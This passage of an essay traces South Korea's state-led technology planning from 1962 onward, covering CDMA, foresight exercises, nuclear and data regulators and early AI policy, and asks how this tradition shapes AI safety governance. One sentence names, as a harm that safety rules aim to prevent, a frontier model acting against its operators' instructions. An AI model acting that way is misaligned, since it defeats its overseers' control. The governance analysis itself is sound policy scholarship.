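# How South Korea's tradition of state-led technology planning shapes its governance of AI safety

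## How the Korean state planned technology and made firms comply, 1962 to 1997

Between the first five-year plan in 1962 and the financial crisis of 1997, South Korean governments chose which industries the country should have, lent firms the money to build them and checked how the firms used it. This method took the country from textiles and wigs to ships, memory chips and mobile telephones. The government now has the different task of regulating artificial intelligence under the AI Basic Act, a framework law in force since 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) enforces the act and is also responsible for helping Korean AI companies grow.

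Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Safety rules for these models are meant to prevent severe harms, such as a model helping an attacker break into a power grid or acting against its operators' instructions, and they apply to the few companies able to build one. Can a state experienced in building industries with firms also make those firms follow safety rules, when their interests may differ from the public's? The planning decades are the place to start because they show what Korean officials could get firms to do, and how.

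### What scholars mean by a developmental state

The idea of the developmental state began with Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). Johnson treated the Ministry of International Trade and Industry as the leading state actor in the Japanese economy, though he granted that other agencies mattered and that the state did not always prevail. In his account, a developmental state takes a view on which industries a country ought to have, while a regulatory state such as the United States sets the rules of competition and leaves the results to the market. In this scheme, making safety rules is routine work for a regulatory state, but a developmental state comes to it late.

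Alice Amsden applied the argument to South Korea in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989). In *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), an essay for The American Prospect, she wrote that many late-industrialising countries subsidised their firms, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gave subsidies in exchange for meeting performance standards, while less successful countries gave them without such conditions. She added that every successful developmental state had disciplined its workers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stood out because they also disciplined business, a difference that matters for safety.

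In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Peter Evans asked why developmental states were not captured by the firms they supported. He thought the bureaucracy needed autonomy, by which he meant recruitment and promotion on merit and a strong corporate spirit. It also had to be embedded, with officials who dealt with company managers constantly and knew their costs and their excuses. Officials needed these ties to plan well, but without autonomy they would end up working for the firms. A safety regulator needs much the same combination, since it depends on companies for knowledge of their own systems and must still be able to refuse them. Evans's theory is therefore compatible with a developmental state that regulates well.

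### Plans, ministries and laboratories

General Park Chung Hee seized power in May 1961 and created the Economic Planning Board that year. The board drew up the economic plans, controlled the national budget and approved foreign loans, so a ministry that wanted to start a project or a company that wanted to borrow abroad had to go to it first. Seven five-year plans, the first starting in 1962 and the last in 1992, set the priorities. These became firmer in 1973, when Park launched a drive to build up steel, ships, machinery, electronics and chemicals. Security was a major reason for the drive. Nathan Lane's economic history of it begins with President Nixon's declaration in 1969 that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, which raised the prospect of a complete American withdrawal from the peninsula.

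Technology needed institutions of its own, because Korean firms of the 1960s had hardly any laboratories. In 1966 the government founded the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), with American aid, to do contract research for industry. A Ministry of Science and Technology followed in 1967. (Organised foresight, and the statutory "basic plans" that now frame Korean science policy, came later.)

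The most important laboratory for AI is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), because Korea's AI Safety Institute opened inside it in November 2024. ETRI descends from several bodies that the government set up in late December 1976, according to ETRI's fiftieth-anniversary chronology. In 1980, during another political upheaval, the government forced sixteen state-funded institutes to merge into eight. The laboratories had to accept the government's plans, but a foreign creditor could delay them. According to ETRI's 25-year history, one of its ancestors, the electronics institute, escaped the 1980 mergers because the World Bank had lent the money for it and objected. The electronics institute was not merged until March 1985.

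### Credit in exchange for results

Conditional support is state money, credit or equipment that a firm keeps only if it meets set targets. In the export drive of the 1960s and 1970s, officials set a national export target and divided it among industries and firms. They gave firms what they needed to meet their targets, above all cheap loans, which they could provide because Park's government had taken over the commercial banks in 1961. Joe Studwell recalls in the Lowy Institute's *Interview How Asia Works Part II* that firms had to file export returns every month, and that Chung Ju-yung, the founder of Hyundai, suddenly became keen on manufacturing for export. If a firm fell short or invested against the plan, officials could ignore its loan applications, let its old loans lapse and closely inspect its tax returns.

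Exports were a good measure of a firm's performance because foreign buyers had to want the goods and pay for them. The payments passed through a state-controlled bank, so managers could not easily explain away the figures. Studwell contrasts this with Proton, Malaysia's national car maker, which had state backing without export discipline. He thinks some industrial learning still took place there, but he rates the return on such projects as very poor.

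Economists disagree about how much this system contributed to Korea's growth. Dani Rodrik (1995) sets out the orthodox account, in which stable macroeconomic policy, public investment and an opening to exports let the country specialise where it had an advantage. He also presents Amsden and Robert Wade's objection that the government had its own industrial priorities and pursued them through subsidies, trade restrictions and administrative guidance. This dispute is more about growth than compliance, and even a sceptic about the growth effects can accept that firms pursued the targets. But firms also had their own reasons to meet the targets, since exporting more usually made them richer, so the export drive is weak evidence of the state's power to compel them.

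### Guidance without a legal order

Under administrative guidance, officials direct firms informally, through a meeting or a telephone call, without a binding legal order or a contract. Unlike conditional support, guidance can leave the target and the reward unstated. In practice the two reinforced each other, because the official giving the guidance often had influence over the firm's credit.

In an extreme case in 1985, the finance minister directed the main bank of Kukje, then one of the country's ten largest business groups, to cut off the group's credit and announce its dissolution, and Kukje fell apart. In 1993 the Constitutional Court held that the minister had acted unconstitutionally because no statute gave him that power. After the judgment, ministries had reason to expect that a court might ask for the legal basis of their instructions.

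Korean officials continued to direct firms informally after the era of state planning ended. ITIF's *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader*, a paper from a Washington think tank that argues for lighter regulation, calls this practice "shadow regulation" and gives a recent example. Korean law did not formally forbid banks to open cryptocurrency trading accounts for companies, but the financial authorities "guided" the banks not to open them, and the banks complied. ITIF concedes that the method suited catch-up growth, when officials could study what had worked abroad and steer firms toward it. In a new field, officials have no such examples to follow.

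That objection has some force for AI safety, because officials who guide firms informally have to know what to ask for. A ministry can change its guidance in a week, while a statute may take years to change. But guidance is weak when a firm ignores it, because nobody can prove that the firm breached an informal suggestion.

### How Korea built a mobile telephone system, 1989 to 1996

ETRI's first large success was TDX, a digital telephone exchange. In the 1970s, Korean households waited two or three years for a telephone line. In *Leap Forward for Future Information Communications*, ETRI recalls asking the government for 24 billion won over five years from 1982, at a time when a large factory cost about 5 billion. The exchange entered commercial service in March 1986. According to Sunil Mani's *Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (2005), ETRI designed the system, four companies manufactured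 it, and Korea Telecom, the state telephone company, paid for the research, set the requirements and ran the qualification tests. The government then used nearly the same arrangement for mobile telephony, with a technology that nobody had yet sold.

That technology was code division multiple access, or CDMA, which lets many calls share the same radio frequencies by giving each call its own code. ETRI had proposed a digital mobile system in 1988, and the Ministry of Communications launched a national project the next year. ETRI first pursued TDMA, a rival method that gives each call its own slice of time and that American and European companies were already close to selling. It switched to CDMA after learning of a test system from Qualcomm, a young American company. ETRI estimated that CDMA could carry ten times as many subscribers as an analogue network and three times as many as TDMA, and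 Korea would not be following anyone. ETRI's *CDMA* (2015) dates the joint development agreement with Qualcomm to 6 May 1991.

Domestic manufacturers wanted GSM, the European standard, rather than CDMA. According to ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, the researchers spent more time persuading people than doing research. Within the government, the Ministry of Commerce and Industry insisted on TDMA for the country's second mobile network, and the Ministry of Communications responded by bringing the CDMA deadline forward two years, to 1995.

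The communications ministry also made CDMA the single national standard and adopted a policy that operators should run their service on Korean equipment. Song Wichin (1999), in *우리나라 복합시스템 제품의 기술혁신패턴*, a Korean-language study of the country's innovation in complex systems, explains why these decisions mattered as much as the research money. The national research project, which cost about 99.6 billion won including the joint work with Qualcomm, lowered the technical risk, while the standard and the reserved market lowered the risk that nobody would buy the equipment. Telephone operators and their customers shared the cost with the state. According to Mani, operators had to give a percentage of their revenues to telecommunications research, and customers paid a special tax when they signed up.

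The manufacturers joined in 1993. Samsung and Hyundai built the control stations, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai the base stations, and Samsung and Goldstar the exchange. ETRI assembled the parts into a system and passed the design back to the companies, which turned it into commercial products. A fourth company, Maxon, also took part. From April 1994, each firm posted 34 engineers to ETRI and Qualcomm to work on the design together.

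A project office inside Korea Mobile Telecom (now SK Telecom), the operator that would have to buy and use the equipment, supervised the work. Song credits this office with settling disputes between ETRI, whose staff leaned towards research, and the manufacturers, who cared about sales. It also used the operator's buying power to make the manufacturers compete. Before commercial launch, it sent them a list of about a thousand test items and held a certification test that required 95 per cent of calls to succeed; they achieved 98 per cent.

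Commercial service opened in January 1996. By the time of the industry's second international CDMA conference, held in Seoul, the country had about 4 million subscribers, more than 80 per cent of the world's CDMA customers, according to RCR Wireless News' *CDMA Faithfuls Talk Future Technologies*. Korean firms still depended on Qualcomm. Mani puts the royalty at 5.25 per cent of the price of each handset, a charge that grew as handsets became more elaborate, and Song reports that patent disputes arose whenever Korean firms tried to improve the system.

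ETRI's accounts of this episode are self-congratulatory, and Song, who worked at a state policy institute, is a better guide to its drawbacks. Officials still treat the episode as a model. Digital Today's *Ryu Je-myeong attends ETRI 50th anniversary ceremony* reports that at the 2026 event, MSIT's vice minister looked back on the institute's achievements and promised to work with it to make Korea a powerhouse in AI.

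### Which demands the state could enforce

A requirement is enforceable when it specifies who must comply and what they must do, and when there is a way to check compliance and a consequence for breach. The export drive met all four conditions. Firms that had borrowed had to meet export targets, officials checked their performance against monthly returns, and a shortfall put a firm's credit at risk.

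The ministry's CDMA project also named its manufacturers, used the thousand technical test items as their targets, and had the project office check the results. Certification was the last stage before commercial sale, so a company that failed risked losing its place in a market that the ministry had reserved for Korean equipment. The companies passed, so we don't know whether the ministry would have excluded one that failed.

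Mani's production figures for the TDX exchange show four manufacturers turning out 6,000 lines each in 1985, then 47,000 or 48,000 each in 1986. Over twelve years, each made between 24 and 28 per cent of the total. Competition rarely produces such even shares. Song attributes them to the state guaranteeing the market and the firms dividing it among themselves, which left them little incentive to improve the exchange once it worked. In this case the tests continued but their consequences faded, even for output, which the planners cared about most.

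The state was weaker at making firms comply on safety. The Industrial Safety and Health Act of 1981 placed duties on employers, gave labour inspectors the power to check compliance and provided for punishment, but practice could be very different from the law. On 29 June 1995, twenty days after ETRI and the manufacturers demonstrated CDMA calls at a Seoul exhibition centre, the Sampoong department store collapsed a few kilometres away and killed 502 people. Its owners had added a floor and altered the structure, and courts later convicted district officials of taking bribes for approvals.

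One disaster is not enough to judge a whole inspection system, and countries without a planning tradition have had collapses too. Corruption is also only part of the explanation. A missed export target showed up within a month in figures that the president himself followed, and everyone from the minister to the plant manager had something to lose by it. A missed safety standard may go unnoticed for years, and the people harmed are often workers or passers-by, who have no seat in the meetings between ministries and firms. Amsden's remark about labour is relevant because a state that kept unions weak had also weakened the people most likely to complain about a dangerous workplace.

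The CDMA project office belonged to the buyer, which would suffer if calls dropped. That gave the office a direct stake in whether the system worked, an advantage a safety inspector lacks. Much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it, so customers' self-interest will not be a substitute for inspection.

Part of the old skill carries over. A list of a thousand test items with a numerical threshold resembles what evaluators of AI models try to write today, and a public laboratory that can run such tests is useful. It is harder to find a case from the planning years in which the state held back a product it wanted, for safety reasons, against the wishes of a favoured firm.

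### Did the developmental state survive 1997?

In December 1997, with its foreign reserves nearly gone, Korea accepted a rescue led by the International Monetary Fund. The terms included closing insolvent banks and opening the financial sector to foreign owners. Scholars have argued ever since about whether the developmental state ended then.

Those who think state-led planning ended can point to the tools the state lost. The government had folded the Economic Planning Board into the finance ministry in 1994. After the 1997 crisis, the banks had new owners and a new supervisor, and the chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai, could raise money and build factories across the world. A firm that did not need state loans had little to fear from missing state targets. Those who hold this view can also argue that planners can follow the leaders while a country is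 catching up, but at the frontier they cannot tell which technology will succeed, and a wrong choice loses them money and public confidence. Joseph Wong drew that conclusion from Korea's biotechnology programme.

Thurbon and Weiss (2019), in *Economic statecraft at the frontier*, dispute this position, though they find "a strong kernel of truth" in the claim that the chaebol have drifted away from the state. They study intelligent robotics, which the government named as one of nine growth engines in 2003 and which four administrations in a row continued to promote. The chaebol held back at first, so officials turned to other firms. As competition intensified, the chaebol reconsidered and joined. They argue that uncertainty at the technological frontier makes the state more useful to firms, because the state can provide long-term funding and act as an early customer.

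*The emergence of a post-developmental state in variegated capitalism* (Woo, 2024), a study of shipbuilding and semiconductors, also found that the state continued to nurture strategic industries while changing which ones it chose. By Mani's figures, ETRI's income rose from about 287 billion won in 1997 to 378 billion in 2003, when some 80 per cent came from the government. But researchers there told him that much of the money now came for short projects with quick results, which made longer research hard to plan.

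Semiconductors show most clearly what the state could still do and what it could not. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. President Moon Jae-in's government wanted large firms to develop replacements with small suppliers, and it raised the subsidy budget from 1.1 trillion won in 2019 to 2.6 trillion in 2021. Yang and Yun (2023), in *When old institutions pay off*, found that Korea avoided the worst of the disruption and made some of the materials at home. But the conglomerates relied mainly on their own subsidiaries and on companies they bought. The government urged them to share technology with small firms through a partnership platform, but they used it to offer finance and business advice instead. Yang and Yun partly blame the government, which looked to the conglomerates for visible results and played down small firms' requests.

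This evidence suggests that state-led planning has survived as a way to promote technology, but less so as a way to compel firms. The chaebol entered robotics when it suited them and followed the part of semiconductor policy that they liked. Firms will often like safety duties least, since testing can delay a product and a bad result can stop it. Officials can no longer rely on loans to make reluctant companies comply. They need either a statute with penalties or a new resource that firms want and the state controls, as MSIT has had since 2025 in its contest to build national AI models.

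## Foresight, basic plans and independent regulators, 1990s to 2020

As the Korean government lost control of credit in the 1990s, it wrote more of its technology planning into statutes. Most of these laws specify which plans ministries must write, whom they must consult and by what date, and require little of companies. Korea eventually wanted regulators for nuclear safety and personal data that could overrule the organisations they supervised. In both fields, it took regulation away from ministries that had other interests to protect.

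### How planning became a legal duty

From January 1967, the Science and Technology Promotion Act required the government to write a long-term science plan. *The Evolution of Korea's Basic Acts on Science and Technology* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2021) traces half a century of attempts to make such plans effective. From 1972 a committee under the prime minister was supposed to coordinate the ministries. By the late 1980s the industry and communications ministries had their own research programmes, some of which overlapped, and budgets did not always follow the committee's decisions.

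A five-year Special Act, passed in April 1997, was meant to fix this. An amendment in January 1999 made the president chair of a new National Science and Technology Council. It also gave a legal basis to the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), which has done most of the routine planning work since.

KISTEP came out of the older Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI). According to Liang Hsiao-yun, who wrote about Korean foresight for a research centre at National Taiwan University, the government separated the two in 1999 because of conflicts between ministries. STEPI kept policy research, while KISTEP runs the forecasts, evaluates state research programmes and helps officials divide the research budget.

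The permanent law took longer, and Oh Jun-geun (2000), a legal scholar who studied which existing statutes it would affect, described nearly ten years of difficult debate. The science ministry and STEPI held a public hearing on the draft in June 2000, with discussants from industry, universities, a legal institute, a newspaper and the research laboratories. The Framework Act on Science and Technology followed in January 2001 and replaced both earlier laws.

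Under the Framework Act, the science minister must write a basic plan every five years that combines the plans of other ministries. Ministries and local governments then write yearly implementation plans, and the minister reviews the previous year's results and reports to the National Assembly. KISTEP's *S&T Plan* page ranks the basic plan above every other national plan for science and technology. The basic plan has lasted through much reorganisation. According to Lee and colleagues, the National Assembly amended the act 33 times in its first twenty years, and governments remodelled the coordinating council in 2010, 2013 and 2018.

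### How a national foresight exercise works

Foresight is organised forecasting of future technologies, used to set research priorities. The Framework Act requires the government to do it periodically and to use the results in policy. Korea held its first exercise in 1993 and 1994, when it aimed to reach the technological level of the G7 countries. The fourth exercise ran from 2010 to 2012 and covered the period up to 2035. *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015) describes it step by step. Choi and Choi both worked at KISTEP, so this is an insiders' account.

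The organisers considered society before technology. They identified eight "megatrends", such as an ageing population, scarcer energy and the rise of China, and divided them into 25 narrower trends. They then asked what risks and opportunities each trend held for Korea, and used the answers to list future needs.

Experts then drew up a list of 652 technologies. Some started from the needs and asked what could meet them, which produced 601 of the entries. Others used patents, scientific papers and technology roadmaps to identify what was likely to appear whether or not anyone needed it, which produced the other 51. The earliest exercises had involved only scientists and engineers, but policymakers and social scientists joined them from the third exercise onwards.

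The list then went to a Delphi survey. Experts in such a survey answer the same questionnaire at least twice, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Experts predict gap of 3-5 years with US, Europe and Japan*. Between rounds they receive an anonymous summary of everyone's forecasts and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop a famous professor or senior official from swaying the rest, a real danger in a hierarchical research system. The method can also produce agreement for its own sake, because a respondent who is unsure can easily settle the matter by moving towards the average.

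In the fourth exercise, 6,248 people answered the first online round and 5,450 the second, compared with 1,590 and 1,198 in the first exercise. Respondents estimated when each technology would work and when the public would use it, in Korea and in the leading country. They also judged how far behind Korea was, who should do the research and what the government should do to help.

On average, they expected the technologies to work by 2021 and to be in wide use by 2023. They put Korea at 63.4 per cent of the leading country's level. The United States led in 495 of the technologies and Japan in 141. Korea came closest to the leader in next-generation memory chips, at 90 per cent.

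Asked about government help, nearly a third of respondents put more research money first. Only 7.1 per cent chose "system improvements", a category that presumably covers changes to laws and rules, and the figure fell to 3.8 per cent for technologies expected after 2022. Developers will naturally ask for money before regulation, so surveying them is a poor way to learn which rules a technology will need, especially when it is still far off.

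The fourth exercise was also the first to include questions about unintended harm. Respondents rated bad effects as relatively likely for gene therapy for fetuses, devices that record a person's whole life in sound and pictures, and a reactor technology that turns uranium into plutonium. KISTEP wrote illustrated scenarios for the public about six of the risky technologies, showing their good and bad effects side by side.

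### From forecast to research budget

Committees responsible for the research budget and the ministries that spend it narrowed the 652 technologies to 120 "national strategic technologies" for the third basic plan, which ran from 2013 to 2017. Every two years KISTEP compares Korea's level in the strategic technologies with that of the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, and officials use the results to revise their roadmaps. The fifth foresight exercise, which looked ahead to 2040, supplied technologies for the fourth basic plan in much the same way.

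The Framework Act links research budgets to the plan through a series of fixed deadlines. Under the current Act, ministries send MSIT their research priorities by 31 October, more than a year before the budget year starts. MSIT replies with the government's investment directions by 15 March. Ministries submit their research budget requests by 31 May, and by 30 June MSIT sends its proposed allocation to the budget ministry, after review by the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology. The budget ministry must follow that review except in special circumstances, such as a change in the overall size of the budget.

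These duties have force inside the government because they specify a ministry, a document and a deadline, and a ministry that ignores them puts its budget at risk. The state had put similar pressure on firms during the export drive, but by the 2000s it was applying that pressure mainly to its own ministries.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

KISTEP later checked 1,109 technologies forecast in the first exercise to exist by 2010. It judged that 470 (42.4 per cent) had fully arrived, 331 had partly arrived and 308 had not arrived at all. Choi and Choi add the first two groups together and report an accuracy of 72.2 per cent.

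The lower figure is safer, because Choi and Choi concede that some "partial" cases depended on the evaluator's point of view or on a vague description of the technology, and KISTEP was grading a system it runs. The check also covers only technologies that the experts listed, so it leaves out important inventions that nobody foresaw. And since officials use the forecasts to help decide what the state funds, some may have come true because officials believed them. When forecasts failed, the most common reason was technical difficulty (33 per cent), followed by poor economic prospects (15.8 per cent) and lack of research money (12.4 per cent).

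*A Study on the Analysis of Validity and Reliability* (2009) examined Korean Delphi forecasts in information technology and biotechnology, and found that accuracy varied partly with the field and the respondents' expertise. A single success rate for the whole exercise may therefore be a poor guide to its value for one fast-moving field such as AI. Forecasts with this kind of record are good enough for spreading research money over hundreds of projects, where the successes can make up for the failures, but they would be a weak basis for deciding in advance which dangers a regulator can ignore.

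### The technology impact assessment

Korean law has a separate procedure for harmful effects, called a technology impact assessment. The government must assess in advance a new technology's likely effects on the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment, and must reflect the results in policy. The 1991 version of the Promotion Act already called for such an assessment, but the government carried out its first only in 2003, under the Framework Act.

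Under the act's enforcement decree, the science minister chooses the topic in consultation with other ministries. KISTEP organises the work and draws candidate topics from the foresight list. An expert committee, which includes people from civic groups, writes the assessment. A citizens' forum of about fifteen people discusses the same technology, and anyone can comment online.

The form of public participation in the assessments changed often. The 2003 assessment, on the merging of nano-, bio- and information technology, involved no citizens, which civic groups and academics criticised. In 2006 KISTEP tried an open citizens' forum on ubiquitous computing. In 2008 it handed public participation over to a civic group, the Center for Democracy in Science and Technology, which chose a citizens' jury at random. The present kind of forum dates from 2011, when assessments became annual. Topics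 since then have included brain-machine interfaces, big data, 3D printing and drones.

Observers disagree about how well this works. Liou (2009), writing from Taiwan, analysed the law and the procedure in *科技評估與民主* and praised the Korean system as far-sighted because it combined several kinds of expertise with public participation. Liou recommended that Taiwan learn from it. Kim, Jung and Bae were less favourable in *시민참여 관점에서의 기술영향평가제도 개선방안 연구*, a Korean-language study of public participation in the assessments, which looked at who actually took part.

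Kim and colleagues used survey answers from 79 of the 80 people who joined the five forums held between 2011 and 2014. About half the members were students in their twenties, most lived in or near Seoul, and 43 per cent had heard of the forum from someone they knew. Nearly two thirds had known little or nothing about impact assessment beforehand. Most thought the process was fair, and Kim and colleagues suggest this was because the organisers tended to pick technologies that no groups were openly fighting over. The scientists who explained a technology to the forum usually stood to gain from its development. The government treated the forum's opinions as reference material, with no formal route into policy.

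The assessment covered AI and gene editing in 2015. The committee first met on 11 September that year, and its papers on AI issues included a state agency's 2010 report on moving beyond the mobile era into an AI era. Korea was therefore using a legal procedure to examine the social effects of AI well before most of the public took an interest.

However, while the decree requires a ministry that receives an assessment to work the findings into its research planning or prepare measures against the harmful effects, it places no duty on companies. The committee therefore could not oblige an AI developer to test a system or report an accident. Korea's first general statutory duties for AI companies took effect more than ten years later, in January 2026.

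### What a Korean basic act usually contains

Korean legislators have used the same design for many technologies. A basic act names a lead minister, who must write a multi-year plan. A council of ministers and experts reviews the plan, ministries carry it out through annual plans, and a public institute does the technical work. Under the *Biotechnology Support Act*, for example, the science minister writes a basic plan, a biotechnology policy council deliberates on it, and annual implementation plans follow. Under the *Framework Act on Intellectual Property*, a council reviews a master plan and a yearly action plan, inspects progress and advises on how to distribute funds.

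Companies appear in these laws mostly as recipients of help. The Framework Act gives them a duty to make their best efforts to carry out research and put the results to good use. This duty specifies who must comply, but it meets none of the other conditions of an enforceable requirement. The science minister may also ask companies for data when preparing a plan or a forecast. An article added in 2014 requires the government to take the necessary measures to address harm from science and technology, but it doesn't specify what those measures should be.

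Companies that took public money had much firmer duties. According to Lee and colleagues, an amendment in 2010 let the government bar participants from state research programmes if they broke their research agreements, and later amendments tightened the rules on recovering misused funds. State support was thus conditional by law. Officials could bar a firm without going to court, but this sanction worked only against firms that wanted further grants.

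There is a reasonable case for the design. Ministries duplicate each other's work, and somebody has to make them share a plan. When a technology is new, legislators may not know what to require of firms, but a light law can at least create a budget and a staff who learn. The drawback comes later, if strict duties become necessary, because the minister who has to propose and enforce them is also the one who writes the plan and is judged by the industry's growth.

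### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

Korea later accepted this drawback for AI, where MSIT both promotes the industry and enforces the AI Basic Act, but it had already decided that the combination was too dangerous for nuclear power. Until 2011, the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology both funded nuclear research and licensed reactors. A second ministry oversaw the state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, and had helped sell four reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009.

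The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty in force since 1996, requires its members, including Korea, to keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Korean governments left licensing where it was for another fifteen years. In March 2011, the Fukushima disaster struck Japan, whose nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Korea's National Assembly passed new legislation within months, and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission opened on 26 October 2011, reporting directly to the president. It could license and inspect reactors, impose penalties and order shutdowns.

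The regulator's first test went badly. On 9 February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor near Busan, down for maintenance, lost all electrical power for twelve minutes. Plant managers concealed the incident for more than a month, although the regulator had inspectors stationed there. It became public after a Busan city councillor overheard talk of it in a restaurant and started asking questions.

In November 2012 the government announced that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts over about ten years, and two reactors at Yonggwang shut down while engineers replaced the parts. In a more serious case in May 2013, the commission acted on an anonymous tip and found that someone had falsified test results for control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. It stopped two reactors and refused to let two others start, although summer was coming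 and the country was short of electricity. Three of the four were already complete, and they stayed offline until January 2014. By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former president of the operator.

With the cable shutdowns, the state gave up something it badly wanted for the sake of safety, which it had rarely done in the planning decades. A ministry responsible for the power supply probably would not have acted as quickly. The commission had the legal power to act and no electricity target to meet.

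But independence from the promoting ministry had not helped the commission find the fraud. The commission relied on documents passed from a cable maker to a testing company to an engineering firm, which approved the tests and belonged to the same state power group as the operator. Everyone in that chain wanted the cables to pass. Outsiders and informants exposed the fraud. In 2014 the National Assembly responded by extending the commission's inspections to suppliers and testing companies.

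In March 2013, two months before the cable case, a new government had also weakened the commission by moving it from the president's office to the prime minister's and lowering the rank of its chair. Another weakness was that Korea had few nuclear experts who had never worked with the industry. In February 2017 the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the commission's decision to extend the life of the Wolsong 1 reactor, partly because two commissioners had worked with the operator too recently to be eligible.

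### Personal data and the 2020 reform

The data protection regulator became independent for different reasons, with trade mattering as much as any disaster. The Personal Information Protection Act of 2011 created a Personal Information Protection Commission, but this was mainly a deliberative body and could not impose penalties. The interior ministry enforced the act, the Korea Communications Commission policed online services under another law, and the Financial Services Commission handled credit data, so a company could answer to three regulators.

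In January 2014 prosecutors revealed that a contractor had stolen about 100 million customer records from three credit card companies. The scandal led to tougher penalties but did not change the division of powers. The pressure to change it came from Europe. Korea wanted an "adequacy" decision from the European Commission, which would let companies move personal data from the European Union to Korea without special contracts for each transfer. One condition under European law is an independent supervisory authority, and Korea's applications stalled over this requirement.

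Korean companies, meanwhile, wanted to use pseudonymised data, meaning records with names and other direct identifiers removed, without asking each person for consent. On 9 January 2020 the National Assembly amended three laws together, strengthening supervision and allowing this use of data. Civic groups objected strongly to the second change because "scientific research" in the new text could include commercial research. Industry gained more data as part of the bargain, which helps to explain why a legislature keen on the data economy accepted stronger supervision.

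The commission reopened on 5 August 2020 as a central government agency with a chair of ministerial rank. It took over the data protection powers of the interior ministry and the communications regulator, and could investigate companies, order them to correct violations and fine online businesses up to 3 per cent of the related revenue. In November it fined Facebook 6.7 billion won for passing on the data of at least 3.3 million Korean users without their consent. The European Commission adopted its adequacy decision on South Korea in December 2021.

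In August 2025 the commission fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won for letting attackers take the data of some 23 million subscribers. The company had been close to the state's technology plans since the CDMA project, so the fine is better evidence of the commission's independence than action against a foreign platform, which is an easy first target for a national regulator.

Some of the old divisions survived the reform. The Financial Services Commission kept its authority over the credit data held by banks and other financial firms. The new commission's first chair had been a vice-minister at the interior ministry, which had just transferred powers to the commission.

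The commission has also found it harder to confront the government than to confront companies. In 2021 it emerged that the justice ministry had let private firms use about 170 million records of travellers, including photographs of their faces, to develop an AI system for identifying people at airports. Civic groups called this a grave breach of privacy. In April 2022 the commission found the use of the data largely lawful, and fined the ministry one million won, less than a thousand dollars, for not disclosing that it had outsourced the work.

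## From AlphaGo to the first AI bills, 2016 to early 2024

AI policy began in the science ministry rather than with the independent regulators. Between 2016 and 2023 the ministry wrote the AI plans, convened the ethics panels and advised lawmakers on the first comprehensive bill. It treated AI as an industry in which Korea was behind.

### The AlphaGo shock

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in a Seoul hotel. Lee had dominated the professional game for over a decade. Few people had expected a machine to master Go so soon, because it allows far more moves than chess. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites Korean headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said many people drank that night.

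Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced 1 trillion won (then about $850 million) for AI by 2020. She was worried about losing the AI race, and Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as saying that Korean society was "ironically lucky" because the shock had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

The science ministry wanted a new research centre near Seoul to be the "pivot" of the national effort. Samsung, LG Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Hyundai Motor agreed to contribute about 3 billion won each, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the ministry required the companies to set up the centre before the state would pay for its core projects.

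Six companies of such different sizes are unlikely to have chosen the same figure independently. The equal shares look more like a levy that officials and firms had agreed on, much as four manufacturers had once divided the market for the TDX telephone exchange. But 18 billion won was less than 2 per cent of what the government was promising. Joining cost the companies little, so their agreement is poor evidence that officials could still make them do anything expensive.

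The government followed with its usual planning documents. In December 2016 the ministries published a master plan for an "intelligent information society", which listed an ethical and legal framework among its tasks. Park lost office over a corruption scandal three months later, but her successor, Moon Jae-in, kept the programme going. In 2017 he set up the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, whose name used a term the World Economic Forum had popularised for AI, big data and connected devices. Its first chair was Chang Byung-gyu, a games entrepreneur. The committee could coordinate ministries and debate policy, but it had no power over companies.

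### Targets for industry, principles for safety

In May 2018 the government announced an AI research strategy worth 2.2 trillion won over five years, with a target of 5,000 new specialists. Officials had also begun to speak of "D.N.A.", for data, network and AI, as the core of industrial policy. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, found that government reports from 2018 and early 2019 gave ethical problems relatively little attention. Policymakers worried more that early regulation would stifle the field.

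The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which all ministries issued together on 17 December 2019, was the first government plan to deal specifically with AI's effects on society. Under the slogan "Beyond IT power towards AI power", it covered the AI industry, the use of AI across the economy, and "human-centred AI". It aimed for Korea to rise from tenth to third in an international ranking of digital competitiveness by 2030 and to gain up to 455 trillion won in economic benefits. The human-centred section called for standards of trustworthiness in line with global norms, but left their content to be decided later.

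Officials could track the ranking every year, as their predecessors had tracked exports every month. They had no comparable figure for safety, such as the number of systems tested or accidents reported, so a minister could neglect safety without missing a target.

The government gave its most practical help with data. AI models learn from large collections of examples, which small companies can rarely afford to assemble, so the government paid for datasets of images, video, text and speech and released them on a website called AI Hub. In July 2020, during the pandemic, it expanded this work under the name "Data Dam". The expansion was part of a Digital New Deal, for which the government planned 58.2 trillion won of public and private spending by 2025.

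### How ministries and firms wrote the ethics principles

Korea's first attempt at AI ethics came from its robotics programme. In 2007 the government drafted a Robot Ethics Charter, hoping that an ethical foundation would help the robot industry grow, but never adopted it. Park and colleagues think this was partly because most Korean robots worked in factories, where the public did not encounter them. Scholars revised the draft in 2018 but failed to revive it.

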